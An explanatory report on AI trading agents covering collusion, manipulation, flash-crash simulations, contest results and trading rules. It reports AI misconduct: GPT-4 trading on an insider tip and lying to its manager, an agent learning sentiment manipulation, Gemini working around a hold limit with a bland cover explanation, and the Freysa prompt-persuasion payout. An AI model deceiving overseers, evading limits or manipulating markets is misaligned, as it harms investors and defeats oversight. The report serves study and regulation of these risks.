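This is harder to coordinate than simple restraint. Once the bubble is large, each speculator wants to sell before the other. And if one breaks from the plan early, no large bubble forms, which leaves little profit to withhold as punishment. The trained agents overcame both problems with more elaborate price triggers, again without communicating. When trend following was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles and made the market more fragile. The trend followers lose money even if the market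 doesn't crash.

### A trader that learned to post

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a trading agent a way to influence people's opinions as well as prices. The agent traded in a simulated exchange that replayed real Nasdaq orders. About every 30 seconds, it chose how many shares to buy or sell and a "sentiment" score for the stock, from −1 to 1. A small Llama language model turned the sentiment score into a social media post. After the agent chose a very high score, the model wrote that Apple was about to experience "a MAJOR MOONSHOT".

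One agent wrote posts and was rewarded according to the percentage change in the value of its own portfolio. A second agent read a sample of posts about once a minute, rated their sentiment with another language model, and traded on the result. The posting agent learned to increase its reward by manipulating the sentiment of its posts.

No part of the system had instructions to deceive anyone. Byrd rewarded portfolio growth, the trading network output a number, and the language model wrote an opinion to match the mood it was given. However, the second agent was an easy target, because Byrd built it so that it could be manipulated and the simulated feed had no moderators or sceptical readers. The experiment shows that an agent can discover this kind of manipulation, but not how much money it would make on a real platform.

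Byrd showed in 2022 that a reinforcement learning agent could learn *spoofing* by accident. Spoofing means showing other traders false demand or supply by placing orders with the intention of cancelling them.

### Language models as traders

Unlike a Q-learner, a language model has already been trained on text about cartels. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five sellers and five buyers traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. All the agents in the main experiments ran on GPT-4.1, with instructions to maximise profit.

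In some sessions the sellers could send each other one message per round. Nobody suggested using the messages to fix prices, though the researchers expected a capable model to take the channel as a hint. Sellers with messages asked for higher and increasingly similar prices, while sellers without them stopped asking for more than the competitive price after the first ten rounds. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without. But sellers with messages made less total profit, about $451 compared with $613, perhaps because high asking prices lost them sales. There were only ten sessions per condition, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap for both trade price and profit.

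Pressure had a clearer effect. In one condition, the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers that failed to maintain healthy profit margins, and the average price rose to $96.26. In another, the exchange announced that it was monitoring messages and would revoke the licences of colluding sellers, and the price fell to $86.24. With both threats, the price was $96.16, so the exchange's warning made almost no difference when the chief executive was also applying pressure. Even then, total profits were no higher than in the sessions without pressure.

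Agrawal and colleagues cite an earlier test as a precedent for putting agents under pressure. In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio. They made clear that the firm forbade insider trading, then pressed GPT-4 to improve its results and gave it a tip about a coming merger. GPT-4 often traded on the tip and then gave its manager a false explanation. Such scenarios are designed to be tempting, so they are a poor guide to how often a deployed agent would misbehave. They do show that an agent may break a written rule when it is under strong pressure to make money.

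Findings about Q-learning may not carry over to language models. A European Central Bank working paper (2026) compared the two in a simulated investment fund whose investors must decide whether to withdraw their money. The Q-learners coordinated well, although they withdrew too much when default was a risk. The language models understood the structure of the game but differed in their beliefs, so they coordinated less well. This is consistent with the auction result, where the sellers mostly needed messages to keep their prices up.

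### Do the experiments carry over to real markets?

The most common objection to Dou and colleagues' results is the length of training. They trained the speculators until no speculator's strategy had changed for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods in all. If each period were one second of US stock trading, training would take from more than three years to over 8,000 years. If each period were a millisecond, it would take from less than a day to about eight years.

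In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a commentary on the paper, Yang (2025) asks whether anyone trains a trading algorithm for so long, since learning in a live market costs money. Real conditions also vary widely between episodes, and there may be too little data to train on. Yet Yang finds the experiments well executed and points to other simulations with similar results, including one in which Q-learning market makers did not undercut each other's prices.

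Newer algorithms weaken the objection that collusion takes too long to learn. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated two firms setting product prices with soft actor-critic, a more modern method. They could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about two trading days at one period per second. In 36% of the simulations, the firms had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. But demand in this model had no randomness, so the algorithms had an easier task than traders do. An earlier review, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), noted that some findings of collusion by Q-learning did not hold when noise was added, and that better learning algorithms might find collusion harder to sustain.

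The speculators were also unusually alike, since in most runs they all used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues found that collusion persisted despite large differences in the forgetting rate, but rival firms with entirely different systems would vary more than that. Real traders may still be more alike than they seem. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents with similar data or the same underlying model may share their errors, so a market that copes well with many independent mistakes may cope badly with shared ones. In the low-noise market, collusion weakened as the number of speculators rose from four to nine.

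Goldstein, one of the three researchers, is more confident about real markets, and in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* he calls the results "quite credible" for them. He argues that the usual worry about experiments on people, that they behave differently in a laboratory, is unlikely to apply to algorithms because they do not distinguish between a laboratory and a market.

This answers only part of the concern. A Q-learning table will behave identically in a simulation and in a market that gives it the same numbers, but Yang doubts that a real market would give it those numbers. The argument is even weaker for a language model, which reads a description of its situation and may be able to detect that it is in a test.

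Goldstein acknowledges that nobody has the data to link particular trades to particular algorithms, so direct evidence of collusion is lacking. The closest real-world evidence is research on German petrol stations, which Dou and colleagues cite to argue that pricing algorithms can lead to collusion and higher prices. The simulations are a good reason to look for collusion in securities markets, but not yet to assume it is happening.

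### Laws that look for intent or communication

Goldstein explains that regulators have traditionally looked for explicit communication or intent before acting against collusion, on the theory that people can't sustain it otherwise. This test is sensible for people because it spares firms whose prices are similar only because their costs are. Regulators using it would miss the collusion among Dou and colleagues' speculators, which exchanged no messages and each maximised only their own profit.

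Manipulation law has a similar difficulty. As Byrd describes the US rules, spoofing requires an intent to cancel the order, and a "pump and dump" requires a false or exaggerated claim made with the intent to raise a price before selling. That intent is hard to find in an agent whose developer asked only for portfolio growth. A prosecutor might have a stronger case against a firm that saw what its agent was doing and left it running.

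Courts have begun to relax the requirement to show that rivals communicated, at least where they share software. *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a ruling of 29 July 2026 by the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit. Hotel guests in Atlantic City had accused several casino hotels of fixing room rates through a pricing program called Rainmaker. The guests said the hotels gave it private data on rates and occupancy and followed its recommendations about 90% of the time. The court found the accusation plausible and held that software can help competitors collude even if they never communicate directly.

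Trading firms that send confidential data to the same vendor could face a similar claim. Two firms that train separate agents on public prices share no vendor and no private data, so the hotel ruling offers little support for a claim against them.

Dou and colleagues discuss a reform suggested in 2018 by the legal economist Joseph Harrington, who asked whether the law should define collusion as high prices sustained by reward and punishment, with or without an agreement. A supervisor could test for this much as Dou and colleagues did, by running a firm's agent in a simulation, forcing a rival to defect and watching for retaliation. The test would catch price-trigger strategies but miss over-pruning, where no agent retaliates. Missing it may be acceptable, since it is hard to see how a law could require a firm to trade more boldly.

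Other proposals change the market instead of the law. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) shows that independent learning algorithms can start cooperating through a statistical link between their experiments, without any threat of punishment, and that trading mechanisms can be designed to resist this. Dou and colleagues also cite work on online shopping platforms, which can keep prices down with rules that respond to sellers' past behaviour but may have to treat sellers unequally. Unequal treatment would be awkward for a stock exchange. Hiding past prices ended price-trigger collusion in the simulation, but it would be even worse for an exchange because ordinary investors rely on those prices.

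Regulators are interested but have not settled on any of these. Fortune (2025) reports that some have approached Dou and Goldstein about their research. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned in November 2026 that autonomous trading agents could collude.

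## Can many trading agents turn a shock into a crash?

Many trading agents can turn a small shock into a crash if they sell for the same reason at nearly the same time and too few traders are willing to buy. This can happen without collusion or price manipulation. Researchers have produced such crashes in simulated markets, but in other experiments, agents built on language models kept prices close to what an asset was worth and copied each other less than people do. The outcome depends largely on whether the agents all make the same mistake or make independent mistakes, which tend to cancel out.

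### How selling feeds on itself

A falling price can lead an agent to sell, perhaps because it has a rule for cutting losses or its language model treats the fall as a sign of bad news. The sale lowers the price a little more, which may lead other agents to sell. We can measure the strength of this feedback loop with a number, *g*, where each 1% fall triggers sales that lower the price by a further *g*%.

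Suppose bad news lowers a price by 2% and *g* is 0.5. The first round of sales takes off another 1%, the next 0.5%, the next 0.25%, and so on. The total fall is

2 + 2g + 2g² + 2g³ + … = 2/(1 − g)

which comes to 4%. If *g* is 0.8, the same shock ends in a fall of 10%. If *g* is 1, every round is as large as the one before and the sum has no limit. A real price would stop falling when the agents had nothing left to sell, or when enough bargain hunters arrived.

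The value of *g* depends on how many agents sell, how much each of them sells, and the market's depth, which is how much people can trade without moving the price far. Suppose each agent sells 50 shares for every 1% fall, and selling 10,000 shares lowers the price by 1%. With 100 agents, *g* is 0.5. With 160 agents it is 0.8, so 60% more agents make the final fall two and a half times as large. With 200 agents it reaches 1. Halving the market's depth has the same effect as doubling the number of agents. Agents that buy after a fall reduce *g*.

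### The 2010 Flash Crash

Simple trading programs contributed to a crash like this long before language models could trade. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were already down more than 4%. They then fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to a report by staff of two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, summarised in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

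An investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth more than $4 billion. Bad economic news from Europe had made markets nervous all day, and sellers were already struggling to find buyers, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010). The program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

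That rule was flawed because high volume did not mean plenty of buyers. Much of the volume came from high-frequency traders (firms whose programs buy and sell within moments) passing the same contracts among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official figures for one 14-second period, in which these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The selling program therefore created a loop of its own, since more trading led it to sell more, even if nobody wanted to keep what it sold. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

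*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined the transaction records and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. A program can therefore add to a crash without changing how it trades.

### Agents that read the same headline

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, examined whether agents built on language models could cause or deepen a flash crash. They first rated 15 academic designs for trading agents. None of the 15 papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. TradingAgents, the most widely used design, took more than four minutes per decision in its fastest configuration. None of the papers described an agent that both recorded where its news came from and checked it against a second source.

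Seven of the designs have public code, and none of it enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. These seven are research prototypes that cannot send orders to a broker. A company that builds a product from one may add its own limits.

Wang and Saxena then tested how three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, would manage a holding of 300 shares. They gave each model 108 market situations, three times each. Half the situations included a false, unsourced report that the company was under investigation. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time the report appeared, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of the shares.

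Without the report, the models behaved differently from one another. Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually sold after a steep fall if the holding was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired the shares, but sometimes sold if the shares were losing money.

The models also read hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three sold everything after a fake press release from 2000. After two later hoaxes, Luna nearly always held its shares, usually pending confirmation. Gemini seemed to recognise one of these later hoaxes, a false news post from 2013 that named Barack Obama. It sold in 28% of cases with the original wording, but in 96% after Wang and Saxena changed the name to "the President". Recognising old hoaxes therefore gives a model little protection against new ones.

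To test how these decisions would affect a price, Wang and Saxena simulated an hour of trading in one asset worth $100. The simulation had up to 800 agents, each holding 300 shares and making a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. The agents bought and sold with the probabilities the researchers had measured in the three models. The market also included "value traders", who bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price fell below $100.

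In this market, selling the same number of shares faster lowers the price more. If someone sells 120,000 shares evenly over ten minutes, that is 200 shares a second, which the value traders will buy once the price has fallen by $2.50. In the simulation, such a sale lowered the price by 2.6%. If 400 agents who together hold the same number of shares all sell within one four-minute cycle, they sell 500 shares a second, and the price has to fall by $6.25 before the value traders buy them all. The simulated fall was larger, at about 9.6%, partly because orders arrived unevenly and each one moved the price further once the market was volatile.

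Wang and Saxena counted any fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. Without agents, the false report lowered the price by 0.1%. It caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% with 200, and every run with 400. Luna's agents also crashed the market in every run with 400 agents, although they never sold in response to a falling price. Many agents reacting to the same report were enough to cause these crashes without a feedback loop.

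The loop did appear when the shock was itself a fall in price. Without agents, a very large sale like the one in 2010 lowered the price by 9.2%. The table shows how much further it fell with DeepSeek agents, which tend to sell when they are losing money. The last column gives the value of *g* that would produce the same result in the formula above.

| DeepSeek agents | Deepest fall | Equivalent *g* |
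|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 0 |
| 200 | 13.8% | 0.33 |
| 400 | 17.3% | 0.47 |
| 800 | 23.7% | 0.61 |

The value of *g* rises more slowly than the number of agents, probably because each agent has only 300 shares to sell and some make their next decision after the worst of the fall. The fall was 10.8% with 400 Gemini agents and stayed at 9.2% with Luna's agents.

### Halts and limits outside the model

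US exchanges have an automatic pause for large stocks, called Limit Up-Limit Down. In the version Wang and Saxena simulated, the price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes, and trading stops for five minutes if the price stays at that boundary for 15 seconds. The pause never started in 300 runs with the false report, because the agents' orders arrived over about four minutes and the average fell along with the price. In the crash modelled on 2010, the pause did start and helped, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%.

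Controls within the agents' own trading software did better. Wang and Saxena tested three:

- **An automatic halt** blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without consulting the language model.
- **Hard limits** cap each agent's position at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position.
- **A second source** must confirm a headline before an agent may act on it.

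The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents. The smaller sale is the ten-minute one described above.

| | False report | Smaller sale | 2010-sized sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Second source only | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
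| Automatic halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Checking for a second source works perfectly in this simulation because the report had no second source. In reality, one news outlet may copy another's mistake, so the check can fail. When Wang and Saxena made it fail for half of 400 agents, the report crashed the market in 88% of runs, unless the agents also had the automatic halt and hard limits.

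A loss limit can turn a shock into a crash if agents sell when they reach it. Many investors use a *stop-loss*, an order that sells automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. This protects one investor, but in the simulation a stop-loss at 3% turned 400 of 450 shocks into price falls of more than half. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits, as in the formula when *g* reaches 1. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend that an agent that reaches its limit should stop trading and keep its shares.

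Faster models would not solve the problem. When 400 DeepSeek agents made a decision every minute instead of every four minutes, they deepened the 2010-sized fall to 35.9%. With the automatic halt and hard limits, the fall stayed close to 9.2%.

The automatic halt also stopped trading when there was no shock, on average 0.6 times an hour among 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times an hour among 400 Gemini agents. In the simulation, the controls helped investors even when bad news was true. When the asset's real value dropped by 8%, agents without controls drove the price about 10% below the new value and sold many of their investors' shares too cheaply. With the controls, the price settled almost exactly at the new value. A halt could still lose investors money if it kept them from selling while the value went on falling.

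### Evidence that agents can steady a market

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that language models in laboratory markets usually traded near an asset's fundamental value, meaning the value of its future income. They seldom produced the booms and busts that human traders produce in the same kind of experiment. Their portfolios were also more alike than people's, which suggests that their strategies were less varied.

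In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated an asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. They started with traders who bought and sold at random and gradually replaced them with language models. The more language models there were, the more closely the price followed the true value. With only language models trading, the average gap between price and true value was 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model. Random traders are a weak baseline, though, because they trade without information about the asset, whereas the models received an estimate of its value.

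Comparing language models with professionals is a more demanding test. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026), who work in the US Federal Reserve system, tested whether language models are prone to herding. They repeated an experiment that two other economists had run with 32 finance professionals in London. Herding often means any case of many traders making the same trade at the same time, but Hansen and Lee use the word only for traders who ignore their own information and follow the crowd.

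In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time, sees the current price and the earlier trades, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. The four language models followed their own hints in 61% of decisions in one version and 97% in another, while the professionals did so in 46% and 51%. The models never herded, and the professionals rarely did, in about 5% and 6% of decisions.

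Some of the models' independence came from a mistake. In one round the price was 62 and most earlier traders had bought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated that the asset was worth 70 with a good hint and 30 with a bad one. This ignored the earlier purchases, which suggested that other traders had received good hints. Given those purchases, the asset was worth 96 with a good hint and 83 with a bad one, so the model should have bought in either case.

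When Hansen and Lee told the models when following the crowd would be profitable, the models followed it in 47% of decisions. A firm that tunes its agents for profit might therefore bring herding back. Herding isn't always harmful, because the crowd is often right. But in simulations based on these decisions, a few runs ended with the price far from the true value because the first traders had received misleading hints and the rest had copied those traders.

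### Independent errors, common inputs and market depth

Hansen and Lee gave each agent its own hint, so one agent's hint could be wrong without the others being wrong too, whereas Wang and Saxena gave nearly all their agents the same false report. An agent that refuses to copy other traders can still sell at the same moment they do, because it has read the same news and reasoned about it the same way.

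Ross and colleagues tested this in their own market by adding misleading commentary. In every round, each agent read eight comments claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. With these comments, adding language models made the price less accurate, and when no random traders were left, the average error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders pushed the price towards the true value, whereas every order had done so with neutral comments. This was a severe test, since the misleading comments were unanimous and told the agents to trade on the lower value.

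A formula from the same paper shows why a larger crowd doesn't remove a shared error. Take the part of each agent's trade that is not a response to the gap between price and value. Let σ² be the variance of that part, ρ its average correlation between agents, and N the number of agents. The variance of the agents' average is then

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the part of the variance divided by N but leaves ρσ² unchanged. In a separate test of seven models, Ross and colleagues measured σ² at 0.021 and ρσ² at 0.010, so ρ is nearly a half. With that correlation, 100 agents would have a variance of about 0.010, almost 50 times the roughly 0.0002 they would have if their errors were independent.

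Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated errors, and it made no clear difference whether both came from the same company. This is the basis for the claim in the paper's title that better models can create riskier systems. The evidence is suggestive but thin, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and each model appears in six of them.

Using a variety of capable models from different companies may not help much if they respond alike. Wang and Saxena's results suggest that variety can weaken the feedback loop in which falling prices trigger more selling, but does little when every agent receives the same false report. With 400 agents divided among the three models, the false report still crashed the market in every run, because all three models tended to treat it as true. But the same mixture deepened the 2010-sized fall to only 12.8%, compared with 17.3% for DeepSeek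 alone, because Luna's agents did not sell in response to the falling price. Variety also won't necessarily calm a market. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that models behave very differently from one another in a laboratory market, and argues that earlier experiments may have looked stable because they included too few kinds of agent.

It takes more similar agents to crash a deeper market. Wang and Saxena's basic market resembles that of a thinly traded stock. When they doubled the number of value traders, the false report no longer caused a crash with 200 agents, but it still did with 400. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash every time. That is only about 1% of the agent-run accounts that Robinhood reported in September 2026, but those accounts would all have to hold the same stock and react the same way within a few minutes. Giving each agent its own decision cycle,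 between one and ten minutes long, cut the share of runs in which 400 agents caused a crash from 100% to 13%, but 600 agents still caused one in 97% of runs.

Market depth can also disappear when it is needed most. To imitate the 2010 flash crash, Wang and Saxena made their simulated market up to five times more sensitive to orders as prices grew volatile. When they removed this effect, 200 agents reacting to the false report never caused a crash.

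## What have trading agents done with real money, and which rules bind them?

In public contests, trading agents have mostly lost money, although the contests were too short to show which models trade well. Agents are trading for ordinary customers anyway, and Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts for agents by September 2026. The main rules on algorithmic trading, which predate these agents, require brokers and trading firms to check orders and stop runaway programs. These controls should catch a gross error by one agent, but not many agents making the same ordinary-looking trade.

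### Alpha Arena

The startup Nof1 runs the best-known contest, Alpha Arena. In its first season, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six language models each had $10,000 to trade six cryptocurrencies on Hyperliquid, an online exchange. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains that all six had the same instructions and price data, but no news. Every two to three minutes, each model chose whether to open, keep or close a position, and no person intervened.

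The models traded perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date that let a trader bet on a price rising or falling. Traders can use leverage to bet far more than the money in their account. In one trade, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an account worth about $10,300 and bought bitcoin contracts worth $67,000. It set them to close automatically if the price rose 2.8% or fell 1.5%. Over nearly 16 hours, it reviewed the position 443 times and kept it each time. The price rose to the upper limit, and Claude gained about $1,840 before fees. If the price had fallen to the lower limit first, Claude would have lost a tenth of the account.

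Only two of the six models finished with a profit. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports final balances posted by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang. A later Chinese account, 新浪网's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), gives different losses for the other four.

| Model | Return, from ForkLog's balances | Return, according to 新浪网 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | +22.3% |
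| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −42.0% | −30.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −45.6% | −56.7% |
| Grok 4 | −57.9% | −45.3% |
| GPT-5 | −58.7% | −62.7% |

On either set of figures, the six accounts together lost between 28% and 30%.

Many of the models' errors were elementary. In trial runs, they took tiny profits so often that fees affected their results more than anything else. Several misread prices listed from newest to oldest, even with a note explaining the order. A small version of Qwen planned to sell at a 0.5% profit, got the arithmetic wrong, noticed the mistake and then held instead of selling. The confidence that models had to state for each trade appeared unrelated to how well they did.

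Gemini 2.5 Flash's behavior in one trial was closer to evasion. Nof1 had temporarily barred the model from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. Its internal reasoning included complaints about the limit. The model then used another command to announce a change of plan, gave a bland explanation, and went back to holding. A compliance officer who read only the explanation would have missed the complaints and the workaround.

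The second round began on 20 November 2025 and lasted about two weeks. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that eight models traded US technology stocks in four contests, with $10,000 each per contest. According to 新浪网, they traded tokens that track share prices rather than the stocks themselves. One contest required defensive trading, one showed the models how their rivals were doing, and one encouraged high leverage. The models lost about a third of the $320,000, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining about 35% with 158 trades in the contest where it could see its rivals' results. Qwen, which had won the first round with 43 trades, made 1,418 under the same prompt.

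Season 2 had not started by late November 2026. Nof1 plans to run it for longer, let the models search the web, and test a model of its own.

### Why the winner may only have been lucky

On 27 October, midway through the first season, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money, but within days the market turned and most of the gains disappeared. In a blog post, *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) simulated traders that bought and sold at random with similar assets, leverage and frequency. About 10% of them did as well as the leading model had by 27 October. If six unskilled traders each have an independent 10% chance of such a result, the chance that at least one achieves it is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, so a leader's high return is weak evidence of skill.

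A longer contest would help distinguish skill from luck, but only slowly. Investors often measure skill with the Sharpe ratio, *S*, which is the average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return typically varies from year to year. Over *T* years, a trader's expected gain grows in proportion to *T* and the typical size of their luck grows in proportion to √*T*, so the ratio of skill to luck is *S*√*T*.

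A trader with an *S* of 1, which is respectable for a professional, has a ratio of only 0.22 after 17 days and would do worse than the safe investment in about 41% of such contests. The ratio would take four years to reach 2, a common threshold for statistical evidence, and the model would be obsolete by then.

Testing a model on past prices is quicker, but the model may have read about what happened next. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, cites a study in which agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62% when they were tested on periods after the model's training data ended. In another study, the reported advantages of language-model strategies largely disappeared when the strategies were tested over 20 years and on more than 100 stocks.

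Results from many contests are more informative than any one winner. The blog Flat Circle compared 11 contests, according to ThinkAdvisor, and found that each had at least one profitable model but the median model made money in only two. Researchers at the University of Hong Kong ran a six-week live test with somewhat newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Returns ranged from nearly +10% for Qwen to −15.1% for DeepSeek, and trading more often did not reliably improve returns. These models date from 2025 and early 2026, so the results may not apply to the more capable ones released since.

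### Customers' accounts and crypto wallets

Robinhood opened its brokerage to agents in May 2026. A product executive told Fortune (2026) that the first products were mainly for particularly tech-savvy customers. Four months later, customers had opened more than 150,000 accounts for agents (Wang and Saxena), but that figure doesn't show how much money the agents manage or whether they make any.

The main protection is the agent's separate account. According to Robinhood (2026), agents could trade only shares at launch, with options, futures and cryptocurrencies to follow. The customer gets an alert after every trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. These features help against a slow run of bad trades if the customer notices the alerts, but they cannot undo a completed trade.

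Robinhood's terms leave the remaining oversight to the customer. The company does not supervise or audit the agents, and it warns that their strategies may be hard to monitor or stop in real time. If a trade looks wrong, though, its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did.

Some crypto agents control a wallet directly, with no broker in between. Freysa, an agent in a public game in November 2024, had instructions never to give away the money in its wallet, and players paid for each attempt to make it do so. After 481 failed attempts, one player got Freysa to treat its command for sending money as a command for receiving money, and it paid out about $47,000. In March 2025, an intruder got into the control panel of AIXBT, an agent that comments on crypto markets, and queued two messages that made it send 55.5 ether, worth about $106,000.

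Both agents lost the money through transfers, not bad trades. Freysa's defence was an instruction that users could persuade the model to ignore, and AIXBT carried out commands from whoever controlled the panel. A cap on transfers, enforced outside both the model and the panel, would have limited both losses.

### Professional firms keep agents away from the order button

Trading firms have been more cautious than Robinhood's customers. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* that firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research. ThinkAdvisor reports that quantitative funds use language models to read news, hedge funds use them to draft memos and banks use them to detect fraud, while people stay involved in decisions to trade real money.

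Many in the industry think fully autonomous traders are still a long way off. Azhang told ThinkAdvisor that giving a language model money and letting it go is "not a thing yet". In his view, models are good at research but poor at judging how much each piece of information matters, so they mistime trades and choose the wrong sizes. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that no AI trading bot he follows has shown a lasting edge. Optiver's *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)* reports that models given the trading firm's intern exam could handle basics such as pricing simple scenarios.

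This view rests on public evidence, which may be misleading. Contest agents lack the private research and fast execution of a good hedge fund, and Flat Circle expects the same agents would do better inside one. Izydorczyk adds that anyone with a successful agent would keep quiet about it. Breeden warned that firms' caution could change quickly. Robinhood's figures show that an agent doesn't have to beat the market to be deployed.

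### What is missing from the logs

When an agent loses money, its owner will want to know why. Ren and colleagues list five things a reviewer needs to reconstruct a trade:

- the information the agent used, with the time it arrived
- the agent's stated reasoning
- a link between the order and its purpose
- the exact model and settings
- any approval or intervention by a person

None of the studies the survey reviewed recorded all five. The most complete studies recorded three. One of these, Alpha Arena, kept the inputs, the reasoning and the link to each order. The survey covers published research, so a bank's private logs may be better.

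Ren and colleagues use an invented case to show what trading records can miss. An agent reads an altered headline about the chipmaker NVIDIA and stores the belief that the company's outlook is good. It buys shares two days later and again two days after that, and then the price falls. The broker's records show both purchases, and the agent's explanation mentions an upgrade. Without a record of what entered the agent's memory and when, nobody can trace the purchases to the altered headline or find out what else it influenced.

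An agent's own explanation is not reliable evidence of why it made a decision. In the insider-trading test described earlier, GPT-4 gave its manager a false explanation. Rerunning the decision may not reveal the reason either, because in one study the leading models repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time. The uncertainty also matters in court, because manipulation law often depends on intent.

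Existing record-keeping rules only partly cover trading agents. US brokers must store electronic records so that any change leaves a trace, but Ren and colleagues find it unsettled whether an agent's prompts, memory and reasoning count as such records. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for systems it classes as high-risk, but it does not class algorithmic trading as high-risk.

### Rules that stop an order

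The US Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers with access to an exchange to check orders before they reach it. A broker's systems must reject orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like errors because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. The broker, rather than the customer, must generally control these checks, so they apply to an agent's orders even if the broker, like Robinhood, does not supervise the agent.

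Such checks were inadequate at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician failed to install new software on one of Knight's eight order-routing servers in the summer of 2012. On 1 August, a signal meant for the new software activated an old, unused function on that server. The function kept sending orders because the code that told it when to stop was no longer connected to it.

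While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made over four million trades in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Automatic emails had flagged an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule.

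The EU's rules for trading algorithms (RTS 6) have applied since 2018 and cover more stages of an algorithm's use. An investment firm must test an algorithm away from the live market, then introduce it with limits on how much it can trade. The firm must cap the price, value and volume of orders, and monitor trading with alerts that arrive within five seconds. After a strategy has been repeated a set number of times, it must stop until a member of staff restarts it. The firm must also have a *kill function*, which immediately cancels all its unexecuted orders.

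The table applies both sets of rules to three failures.

| Failure | US Market Access Rule | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| A program sends orders in an endless loop, as at Knight | Capital limits should block it | The repeat limit should stop it, and the kill function cancels waiting orders |
| An agent buys 200 shares instead of $200 worth | Probably allows it, because the order is small | Probably allow it, unless testing revealed the misunderstanding |
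| Hundreds of customers' agents sell after one false report | Probably allows it, because each order is normal | Probably allow it, and the kill function can't reverse completed sales |

The third failure is the one that crashed the simulated market in the previous section.

Language models also undermine the testing rules' assumption, noted by Ren and colleagues, that an approved program behaves the same way until its owner changes it. A vendor may update a language model that a company rents, so the version in use is no longer the one that passed the test. In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, reaffirmed that a firm is fully responsible for algorithms it gets from others, but this does not make such updates easier to detect.

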